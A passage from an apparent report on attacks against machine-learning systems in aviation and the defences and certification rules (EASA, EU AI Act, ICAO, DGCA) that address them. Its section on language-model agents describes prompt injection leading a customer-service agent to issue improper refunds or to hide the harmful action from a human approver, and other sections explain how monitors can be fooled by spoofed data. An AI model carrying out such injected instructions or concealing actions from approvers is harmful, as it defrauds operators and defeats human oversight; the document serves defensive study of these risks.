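Without a defence, a model can lose nearly all its accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports tests of eight models on a set of aircraft pictures. The models classified 79% to 87% of unaltered pictures correctly, but fewer than 1% under the strongest attacks.

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it and teaches it the correct answers for the altered examples. In the notation used earlier for evasion attacks, training now minimises the average, over all the examples, of

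the largest L(f(x + d), y), with ‖d‖ no larger than e

The developer has to keep repeating the attack because the model's weak points change during training. An attack with ten steps makes training take about eleven times as much computation.

Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate in normal use. Madry and colleagues measured this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), using small pictures of ten kinds of object, including aeroplanes. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a strong white-box attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. The model therefore made more than twice as many mistakes on unaltered pictures, which is a serious drawback if attacks are rare. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, still describe the trade-off as inherent to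 adversarial training, although their method reduces it.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Passing a test shows only that the model resisted the attack used, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. In experiments on road signs, *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that a detector's robustness varied with the attacks used in training and testing.

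Defences against patches seen from the air have performed poorly. *ARMOR* (2026) studied object detectors trained on little data and found adversarial training unstable and ineffective in every setting. A patch cut the undefended detector's average confidence from 0.83 to 0.14. When the attacker designed the patch with the defence in mind, confidence was still only 0.14 to 0.30 with most of the other defences. The paper's own training method kept it highest, at 0.62.

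### Proof for small networks

A developer can sometimes prove that no input in a given range will produce a wrong answer. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, whose experimental collision avoidance networks have only five inputs each. Each unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once a proof program fixes which of these two things each unit does, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits.

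*Reluplex* (2017) presented a program that avoids most of these combinations by fixing a unit only when necessary. The program checked ten properties, including those below.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "no action" scores better than a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "no action" is never the worst-scored advice | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
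| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "no action" (two properties) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "no action" | False for the one network tested |

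The proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. Tools have improved since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks. Some of those checks had originally taken days.

Proof programs can also contain mistakes. The contest deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one, and some of its problems had hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools.

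A proof's usefulness also depends on the property it covers. The developers later accepted the 35 failures in the second row because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which made the property too strict. Other properties may be too weak, since correct advice at one moment does not ensure a safe flight. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* examined whole encounters and usually found a near-collision within a minute of computing. It proved safety only for a version of the system that rounded its inputs, and only at certain speeds. One proof covered the intruder's full range of speeds, but only for an aircraft flying at about 590 to 710 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. Another covered one pair of fixed speeds, about 118 knots for the aircraft and 110 for the intruder. Both proofs assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight.

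*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* takes a simpler approach, checking the simplified HCAS networks against the original tables at every point of a grid of about 2.2 million possible inputs. The networks matched the tables at 99.65% of the points. A small table, which the software consults first, stores the correct advice for the rest. The combined system needs less than 5 megabytes and always matches the original tables on the grid. It rounds inputs between grid points to the nearest one, and the guarantee doesn't cover the effect of that rounding. A full-scale collision avoidance system would also need a much larger grid.

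Exhaustive proof is much harder for camera-based systems. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) shrank its runway pictures to 32 by 32 pixels so that the proof tools could handle them. The originals in such collections can have around six million pixels. The study also tested only whether a picture contained a runway, while a landing aid has to find the runway's corners.

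### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with much larger image models. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and chooses the class that the model gives most often. The noise is larger than the attacker's change and tends to drown it out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

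R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of the second most common. z is the inverse normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

Suppose s = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then z(pA) is 1.28 and z(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. An attacker could change one pixel by almost 0.32, or 100 pixels by almost 0.032 each (about eight brightness steps), without changing the answer.

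More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Correct answer guaranteed within the radius | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The software has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Classifying many copies of each picture may also take too long for an aircraft on approach.

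A radius of 0.32 offers almost no protection against a patch, which changes relatively few pixels by a large amount. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each by 0.5 has a size of 0.5 × √2,500 = 25, nearly 80 times the radius. Other defences target patches directly, including PatchCleanser, which Ghazanfari and colleagues list for air taxis. It covers different parts of the picture in turn and checks whether the answer changes. Its guarantee applies only to patches up to a size the developer chooses in advance.

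The radius is even less useful against GNSS spoofing, in which a false radio signal can move an aircraft's reported position by kilometres, far more than any small radius would cover. A conflict detector is also supposed to change its answer when an aircraft's position changes. Smoothing can keep the answer steady for positions near the reported one, but it cannot verify that the aircraft is there.

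### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a learned component in an aircraft without fully trusting it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a monitor that watches the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when continued use of the learned controller can no longer be justified. *GURU* (2026) reports that engineers have adapted this design, called the Simplex architecture, for flight control and spacecraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a related safety filter on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

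The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still avoid an accident. Suppose an air taxi is flying towards a building at 20 metres per second. It takes half a second to switch controllers and can then brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres for the switch and 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop, so the monitor must trigger the switch at least 60 metres from the building. A larger distance would add a safety margin but cause more unnecessary stops.

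If the monitor and the simple controller work correctly, the air taxi will stop in time whatever the learned controller does, even if an attacker has taken it over. The weak point is the monitor's information. If GNSS spoofing makes the air taxi appear 100 metres farther from the building than it is, the air taxi will hit the building before the monitor reacts. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of mobile radio networks, points out that existing guarantees assume the monitor's errors are either zero or random. Those guarantees therefore do not cover errors that an attacker introduces deliberately.

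Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor for a camera-based landing aid. It adapts a check that GNSS receivers use to find faulty satellite measurements:

1. The network marks the runway's four corners and estimates its uncertainty about each.
2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the corners best.
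3. It calculates where the corners should appear from that position.
4. It compares these with the network's corners, allowing for the uncertainty, and rejects the result if the differences are too large.

The four runway corners give eight coordinates, and the position and orientation account for six of them, leaving only two to reveal an error. In the team's test, this was enough for the check to clearly separate normal pictures from ones in which they had moved the far end of the runway 184 metres closer.

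The test used artificial errors, not attacks. Valentin and colleagues note that the check cannot detect a fault if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated. An attacker who shifted all the runway's apparent corners consistently could therefore produce a believable false position. This is harder than misplacing one end of the runway, so the check probably blocks the easier attacks.

A monitor may also need to recognise pictures unlike those in the tests. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), one method is to compare the outputs of several models, which tend to differ on unfamiliar pictures. This method is weaker against an attacker, because a picture altered to mislead one model often misleads others too.

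### Cross-checks between sensors

Comparing data from different sensors works against false signals that training would not help a model recognise. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend checking ADS-B reports against multilateration, and camera data against laser measurements. The false-track detectors described earlier can add another check.

The smallest error the comparison can reveal depends on the sensors' accuracy. Suppose a satellite position has a typical error of 5 metres and a camera position one of 20 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two positions has a typical size of √(5² + 20²), or about 21 metres. An alarm set at three times this size would not sound for differences below about 62 metres, so an attacker could move the satellite position by several tens of metres without setting it off. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms.

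When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can identify the faulty one by majority vote, but only if all three are independent. Suppose a system compares the navigation computer's position, the aircraft's ADS-B report and a radar position. GNSS usually feeds both the computer and the ADS-B report, so a single spoofed signal would outvote the correct radar position two to one.

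Inertial navigation calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, so it needs no outside signal, but it gradually drifts, and many aircraft use GNSS to correct it. If a spoofed GNSS position moves slowly enough, these corrections can pull the inertial position along with it. An aircraft can keep a separate, uncorrected inertial position for comparison, but on an airliner this typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour. After ten minutes, it might be 300 metres out, which is accurate enough to expose a false position several kilometres away but not to guide a landing.

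### Protecting the data and the model

A digital signature is the most reliable defence against tampering with stored files. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the finished model and signs it with a secret key. The operator's computer recalculates the fingerprint before loading the model, and it will not match the signed one if anyone has changed even one bit. This protects the model on its way from the supplier, but it does not detect poisoned training data, so a supplier can unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

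Provenance records cover the earlier stages by showing where each piece of data came from and who changed it. For navigation data, Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest audits based on Merkle trees, which combine fingerprints of the records in pairs until one is left. An auditor can then confirm that a record belongs to a set of a million by checking about 20 fingerprints. The audit would reveal changes made after the data was recorded, but it would not detect an ADS-B track that was already false when the receiver recorded it. Developers therefore still need the comparisons with independent sources described earlier.

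In controlled retraining, the developer tests each new model on trusted data that outsiders cannot influence before it enters service. The developer also compares it with the current model, and keeps the current model in case the new one fails. Comparing each model only with the previous version can miss slow poisoning. If false data raises a detector's alarm threshold by 5% a month, each monthly update would pass a 10% limit on changes, but after a year the threshold would be about 80% higher. The developer should therefore also compare each update with the original model. These checks delay updates, including those that fix faults.

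A model with a backdoor can pass all these tests because the test data does not contain the backdoor's trigger. Ghazanfari and colleagues list two methods of looking for backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for almost any picture. STRIP blends each new picture with others and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes. Neither method can prove that a model has no backdoor, and both may miss a more complicated trigger.

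### Limiting language-model agents

Filters and better training reduce prompt injection, but some attempts still succeed, as the tests described earlier show. Limiting what an agent can do after a successful injection is more dependable. Conventional software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because an attacker may get the model to ignore its instructions.

An airline could give a customer service agent built on AI access only to the logged-in customer's bookings. The payment system could send refunds only to the original card, so someone who tricked the agent into refunding a stranger's ticket would gain nothing. An airline can also separate reading from acting, so that an agent that reads emails from strangers cannot change bookings.

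These limits make the agent less useful. A customer whose card has expired would have to wait for a member of staff, and an agent needs broad permissions to rebook thousands of passengers after a storm. Approving 2,000 rebookings at 30 seconds each would take one person nearly 17 hours. Airlines will probably require approval only for unusual or expensive actions, so attackers could still carry out many small ones.

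Approval also fails if the person sees only what the agent has written, because an attack can make the agent leave out the harmful action. The approval screen should therefore take the amount, recipient and booking directly from the airline's systems. Staff who approve hundreds of correct requests may still stop reading them carefully.

### People as the last check

Pilots and controllers deal well with failures they can see, as they did in Delhi in November 2025, but a wrong answer that looks plausible is harder for them to catch.

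Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students a reliable but imperfect computer aid for a simulated flight task. These students missed more events than those without the aid, because they often overlooked problems that it failed to report. They also followed wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. An earlier simulator study by some of the same researchers found similar mistakes among professional airline pilots. Neither study involved machine learning or an attacker, but a misled model could also fail to report a problem or give wrong advice.

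People may also have too little time to respond to an error. An aircraft descending at 3 degrees and 70 metres per second reaches the runway about 17 seconds after passing 200 feet. In that time the crew would have to notice the error, decide which information to trust and begin to climb. A dispatcher who receives a wrong forecast hours before a flight has far more time to check it.

People can best check a model when they have information it did not supply, such as a pilot's own view of the runway. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* has a chapter on human factors that covers explanations, errors and failures. Explanations can help, but an explanation calculated from a false input may make the wrong answer more convincing.

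Operators also have to remain able to work manually. Crews need practice in flying without the aid, and control centres need enough staff to work without their software. Even then, manual work is slower, as the delays in Delhi showed.

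## What must be shown before a machine-learning component is approved for use?

The European Union, the United States and India all lack complete, binding certification rules for machine learning. A company that wants to put a trained model in an aircraft must meet the rules for ordinary software and systems, then agree with the authority on how to handle anything those rules don't cover. EASA has done the most to set out how to fill these gaps, first in guidance and since November 2025 in draft rules.

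Many ground tools, such as booking assistants, need no certificate. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA proposes a test for the tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on that output in safety-related work without such a check. A fault predictor that only prompts extra inspections might therefore not need qualification, while one used to justify skipping inspections probably would.

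### The existing route for software and security

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Authorities accept the standard as one way to comply with their rules, though it is not a law. The developer works out the worst effect a failure could have, which sets the software's level. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

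| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition's own effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
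| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

While DO-178C deals with mistakes, DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) deals with attacks. Its companion standards include DO-356A, which gives methods for the security assessment, and DO-355A, which covers keeping the aircraft secure in service. Since 2021, EASA's specifications for new large aeroplanes have required protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could affect safety. EASA accepts these standards as a way to show that protection.

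The camera-based landing aid described earlier relies on stored coordinates for the corners of each runway. One part of its security assessment might go as follows:

1. The developer describes a threat scenario, in which someone alters the coordinates on their way from the supplier to the aircraft.
2. Safety engineers judge the severity. The aid would calculate a false position, and in low cloud the crew might not notice before the aircraft hit the ground, so they class the result as catastrophic.
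3. The developer chooses a security measure. The supplier signs the file, and the aircraft rejects any file whose signature does not match.
4. The developer produces evidence. Tests show that the aircraft rejects altered files, and people who did not design the measure try to get around it.

The more severe the result, the less likely a successful attack must be and the stronger the evidence has to be.

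### Where a trained model does not fit

An attacker could instead leave the file unchanged and place a printed pattern beside the runway that makes the neural network misplace the corners. The severity is the same, but the other steps no longer work well. DO-326A's definition of an unauthorised electronic interaction includes malicious software and forged data but excludes physical attacks, so the printed pattern may fall outside the assessment.

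If the authority does count it, a signature does not help, because the camera, the network and all the files are genuine. The evidence is also weaker, because passing tests with some patterns does not rule out failure with others, and mathematical proof is not yet practical for a network of this size.

A different difficulty with DO-178C is that a developer could come close to the test coverage it requires for Level A and still learn almost nothing about how a neural network handles pictures outside the test. The code that runs the network consists mostly of short loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero, so a single picture can exercise almost every statement and both outcomes of the comparison with zero.

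Testing on more pictures helps, but it is not enough. If n independent tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A perfect result on 57,000 pictures, the number Lébé and colleagues used for training, would put the rate below about 1 in 19,000. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure of an airliner system is one per billion flight hours, and showing that a system meets it would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Even that would be weak evidence of security against attacks, since an attacker looks for the rare inputs that fail.

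Virk and Virk conclude that AI requires methods beyond DO-178C and DO-326A. They find that current practice does not address some risks, including contaminated training data.

### EASA's guidance

EASA's main attempt to fill the gap is its concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA says the paper offers usable objectives but is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". It can still affect a particular project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which records an issue the agency and the applicant have to settle.

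EASA's guidance has four parts. The applicant analyses what the component is for and what could go wrong, gathers evidence about how it was built, designs it around the people who will use it, and adds protection against any remaining risk. EASA included the last part because it accepts that it may not be possible to explain a model's behaviour completely.

Most of the evidence comes from what EASA calls learning assurance, which replaces tracing each piece of code to a requirement. For the landing aid, the applicant would first define the operational domain, meaning the runways, weather, light and approach angles in which the aid is supposed to work. The applicant would then show that the training pictures represent that domain, test the trained network on separate pictures, and check that it behaves the same on the aircraft's computer.

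The section on information security is only about three pages long. It has three main objectives:

- The applicant identifies the security risks to safety that machine learning adds, for the component and for its data.
- The applicant documents how it will reduce them.
- The applicant verifies that the measures work.

A separate passage adjusts these objectives to the level of risk. The objectives would require the applicant to consider the printed pattern even if DO-326A left it out. But they do not set an attack budget, so the applicant and EASA still have to agree how large a pattern the landing aid must withstand. This is probably the hardest question in the assessment, and two projects could get different answers.

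EASA tried parts of the guidance on Daedalean's visual landing system and Boeing's automatic taxiing system. A draft of Issue 03, which EASA opened for comment until 12 August 2026, adds knowledge-based AI, Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

### The draft rules in NPA 2025-07

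EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with suggested ways of meeting them. EASA's explanation of the proposal, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, gives the main requirements:

- On data, organisations would define the operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. They would keep these datasets independent, control their quality and be able to trace where the data came from.
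- On robustness, they would verify performance and deal with unintended behaviour, including on inputs from outside the operational domain.
- On human oversight, users would have to understand the system's limits and be able to step in safely. Requirements would depend on how much authority the system has and how much harm it could do.
- On monitoring, organisations would set measurable indicators, detect deviations in service and keep records that investigators can follow.

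Safety-related models could not keep learning in service. They would learn offline, and each update would go through a controlled and documented change process. This would also help security, because an attacker could not gradually poison a model through the data it receives in flight, though they could still poison the data for the next update.

EASA's proposal responds to a part of the EU AI Act that includes the security requirements in Article 15. That article requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. EASA's explanation in Halldale does not list security requirements separately, but the final specifications will have to address the same threats.

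The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI any authority. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would rule out Level 2 systems, which act by themselves under human oversight. The dispute may not affect products soon, because EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems before 2035, according to what Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale. EASA also intends to start by limiting how critical an AI system's task can be.

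The consultation has closed, but EASA had not published an outcome by September 2026. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped draft the proposal included the FAA, Boeing, Thales, the training company CAE and Amazon, so some companies that may have to follow the rules helped write them.

A second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and sets of rules to amend, covering airworthiness, air operations, air traffic services, airports and Part-IS, the EU's information security rules for aviation organisations. The second proposal was not in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* at the end of May 2026, and the agency's September paper lists only the first. Until the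 connecting rules exist, an airline has no general duty to follow the specifications, even if EASA adopts them.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include safety components of products that already need an outside safety check. Annex I divides the relevant product laws into two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices and toys, the Act's requirements apply directly, and manufacturers use the CE mark to declare that their products meet them.

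Aviation law is in Section B. Under Article 2(2), only a few parts of the Act apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. They are the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, a new article on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. (The Annex I entry for the EU's main aviation safety law mentions only unmanned aircraft, so its effect on airliners is open to argument. No reading puts airliners in Section A.)

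Article 108 amends the aviation safety law so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The duty is on the Commission, so an aircraft maker has to meet them only once they appear in an aviation rule or in the conditions for its certificate.

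The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, confirms that aviation keeps its own system of conformity assessment and enforcement. Some trade pages get this wrong. For example, *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation*, by the software vendor iFactory, says that all high-risk aviation AI will need CE marking before deployment. Many small drones do carry a CE mark, but they need it under the EU's drone rules.

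The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Several of its changes affect aviation.

Article 108 originally covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic services and drones. The amendment, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, adds the same paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation safety law. Those articles concern aircrew, air operations, airports and air traffic controllers. Future rules for airlines and airports will therefore also have to take the AI requirements into account.

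The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger people. A model that suggests fuel-saving speeds would probably not count, but one that decides how much fuel to load could.

The new Article 60a lets EU countries allow real-world trials of high-risk AI in Section B products. The company and the national authority must first agree on a plan, and aviation rules still apply.

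For the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, such as some biometric systems, the high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For products under Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Annex I date has little direct effect on aircraft, because the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to write the requirements into aviation rules.

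The Act can apply directly to AI that airlines and airports use for purposes unrelated to aircraft certification. A face recognition system that identifies people at a distance, without their taking part, is high-risk and will need CE marking. One that only confirms that a passenger matches their passport is not in that category. A customer service chatbot must make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. Companies that use AI must also take steps to help their staff understand it, though the July amendment removed the duty to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

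### The industry standard and the FAA

The closest thing to a DO-178C for machine learning will be ARP6983, or ED-324 in Europe, which a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, is writing. In their 2026 monograph, Virk and Virk still call it upcoming and give 2025–2026 as the expected date. They expect it to cover training data, testing, human oversight and limits on what the model can do. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, include the committee among the groups EASA works with. The standard will be voluntary once published, and an applicant will be able to rely on it only if the authority accepts it as a way to comply.

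The FAA has no certification standard for AI. Virk and Virk report that applicants must meet the existing safety regulations and use DO-178C, and that the agency currently permits AI only in non-critical decision support. In its July 2024 roadmap for AI safety, a plan that creates no duties, the FAA separates models that stop learning before use from models that keep learning in service. It proposes to start with lower-risk uses and learn from them.

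Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has handled the security of aircraft networks case by case, setting special conditions for each new design. In August 2024 it proposed a permanent rule for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Applicants would have to identify and assess threats from unauthorised electronic interactions and reduce the risk. Like an EASA proposal, the rule is not binding until the agency issues a final version, and the special conditions apply in the meantime. Because the proposed rule concerns electronic interactions, on its own it may not cover a printed pattern either.

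### Approval in India

DGCA has no certification rule specific to AI. India's 2024 aviation law, the Bharatiya Vayuyan Adhiniyam, does not deal with AI either, according to Virk and Virk. An AI component would therefore have to go through the ordinary approval process for its aircraft.

The rules for that approval will change on 1 January 2027, when the Bharatiya Vayuyan Niyam, 2026 replaces the Aircraft Rules, 1937. According to IANS's *New Bharatiya Vayuyan Niyam, 2026 rules for civil aviation sector* (2026), a report on the government's explainer, DGCA may issue a type certificate, which approves the design, for an aircraft, engine or propeller designed in India, and may validate or accept the foreign certificate for a foreign design, subject to conditions. IANS mentions no provision on AI.

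Indian airlines fly mostly Airbus and Boeing airliners, so the first detailed assessment of any machine learning on board will usually happen in Europe or the United States. This saves DGCA from repeating work that needs rare expertise, but DGCA can rely on a foreign approval only to the extent that the evidence behind it fits Indian conditions. If the training images for a landing aid include few hazy approaches or few Indian runways, that evidence may not hold at Delhi in winter. GNSS spoofing near Delhi and the border with Pakistan could also remove the satellite position cross-check that a foreign assessor relied on. DGCA has the power to attach conditions and could use it to ask for evidence on both points.

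The Niyam also lets DGCA issue directives when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to affect other products of the same design. A weakness in a trained model could qualify, since every aircraft of that type would carry the same model. DGCA generally publishes drafts of these directives for 30 days of comment. That would be too slow for an attack already under way, so it would need to use one of the exceptions to the comment period.

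Virk and Virk propose an AI certification framework within DGCA's Civil Aviation Requirements, introduced in phases up to 2035. They also want regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under supervision, and a separate authority to certify AI in military aircraft. If DGCA also adopted their scale of AI levels, "Level 2" would mean something different in India than on a European certificate.

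DGCA could take some useful steps without waiting for a new framework. EASA's September paper advises authorities in the region to find out where AI is already used in safety-related work and to set up a group that includes cybersecurity specialists. It also suggests questions for applicants, such as how they protected their datasets and how they will detect cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

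## What do international and foreign rules require of operators?

International and foreign rules require operators to protect the systems and data that aviation depends on. Most of these duties do not mention machine learning but are broad enough to cover it. ICAO's standard applies to operators only through national law. The European Union's information security rules for aviation organisations, known as Part-IS, are the most detailed, but they do not bind an Indian airline just because it flies to Europe. In the United States, the TSA sets cybersecurity duties through the security programmes it requires of airlines and airports.

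### How ICAO's cyber standard reaches an airline

Standard 4.9.1 in ICAO's *Annex 17 — Aviation Security* (2022) requires each state to ensure that operators identify the critical computer systems and data they use for civil aviation and protect them from "unlawful interference", with measures based on a risk assessment. Recommendation 4.9.2 adds that the measures should protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Where the risk assessment calls for it, the measures should also include security by design, supply chain security, separate networks and limits on remote access.

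Neither text mentions machine learning, but a trained model can be part of a critical system. The standard does not limit interference to electronic attacks, so it could cover a printed pattern beside a runway, which the aircraft security standard DO-326A may leave out. It would not cover a model that becomes less accurate without interference.

The standard reaches an airline in several steps, most of which Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/714* (2026) sets out in connection with another annex:

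1. The ICAO Council, a body of 36 states, adopts the standard or an amendment to it.
2. The text takes effect about three months later, or after a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of member states register their disapproval.
3. Each state brings its own rules into line. Otherwise it must notify ICAO of the difference immediately.
4. The state decides which operators the duty covers, in its national security programme or another official document.
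5. Those operators comply with the national text.

The fourth step gives states much freedom. A footnote in ICAO's *Global Cyber Risk Considerations* (2025) confirms that each state defines the operators covered by Standard 4.9.1, so two airlines in different states could have different duties for the same fault predictor. States must notify ICAO only of differences from standards. Supply chain security appears only in the recommendation, so a state can leave it out without notifying ICAO, even though it may be the most important part of the text for an airline that buys its models from suppliers.

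ICAO checks states' compliance through security audits, but its *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 13* (2025) endorses only limited disclosure of the results. An airline may also have trouble finding out how to comply well. According to ICAO's *Guidance Material*, the guidance on Standard 4.9.1 is in Chapter 18 of the Aviation Security Manual, which is restricted.

### ICAO's strategy and its work on AI

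ICAO's 2019 *Aviation Cybersecurity Strategy* has seven parts: international cooperation, governance, legislation, policy, information sharing, incident management, and training and culture. ICAO's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* turns the strategy into tasks for ICAO, states and industry. Neither document is binding.

In October 2025, the ICAO Assembly, in which all member states have a seat, replaced its earlier cybersecurity resolution with Resolution A42-19. The new resolution, published in ICAO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Assembly* (2025), does not mention AI. It "calls upon" states and industry to carry out the strategy. States should write national aviation cybersecurity plans, name the authority in charge, and make sure that critical systems are secure by design and that incident response plans exist and are practised.

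The same Assembly did discuss AI, but mainly as a tool for security screening. China described its progress in detecting prohibited items automatically in X-ray images, and South Korea said international guidance was needed on certifying the performance of such systems. The committee that discussed these papers welcomed a new AI task force under ICAO's Aviation Security Panel. ICAO said the task force would emphasise standard certification frameworks and ways of evaluating AI performance. This work may not include tests against deliberate attacks, such as those using the shaped metal objects described earlier. The committee's conclusions mention AI's "risks and limitations" but do not discuss such attacks.

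*Global Cyber Risk Considerations* names machine learning as one of the technologies behind aviation's digitalisation, which has widened the range of cyber threats. It also gives operators a method for adding cyber risks to their existing risk assessments. For a tool that sets the landing order at an airport (an example that is not in the document), the method might work like this:

1. Aviation staff take the existing safety assessment for arrivals and list the data and systems behind it, including the tool and its feed of aircraft positions.
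2. Cybersecurity staff describe an attack, such as false positions that mislead the tool. They first rate its likelihood from the attacker's intent and ability, ignoring existing protections, and then judge the likely harm and the weaknesses that remain.
3. Aviation staff update the safety assessment with the result.
4. Both groups compare the new risk with the original target. If it is too high, they add protections and check that these do not create new problems.

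The second step is useful for machine learning because it does not require a record of past attacks, and aviation has no such record for trained models.

New standards will probably take some time. ICAO reviewed 16 annexes in 2022 to find where they might need cybersecurity provisions, according to its *Cybersecurity in Civil Aviation* (2025), and a task force then took up the work. ECAC's *European preparation for the fifth meeting of the ICAO Cybersecurity Panel* (2026) reports that European experts were still discussing the results and a draft cybersecurity manual in May 2026. International associations of manufacturers and airline pilots had asked the ICAO Assembly to speed up the work on standards.

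### Who has to comply with Part-IS

Part-IS consists of two binding regulations. Regulation 2022/1645 has applied since 16 October 2025 to organisations that design or make aircraft, and to airport operators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) has applied since 22 February 2026 to airlines, maintenance organisations, air traffic service providers, training organisations and several smaller groups. EASA's FAQ, *Information Security (Part-IS)*, explains that EU law required two separate acts and that the dates differ because publication of the second was delayed.

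Article 2 covers airlines that are subject to the EU's own rules for air operators. An Indian airline flying to Europe holds an Indian operating certificate and an EASA authorisation for foreign airlines. Holding these does not bring it into scope, but other EASA approvals can.

| Organisation | Does Part-IS apply? |
|---|---|
| Airline with an EU operating certificate | Yes, unless it flies only certain light aircraft |
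| Indian airline that flies to Europe | No |
| That airline's maintenance branch, if it holds an EASA approval | Yes, for the part of the organisation under the approval |
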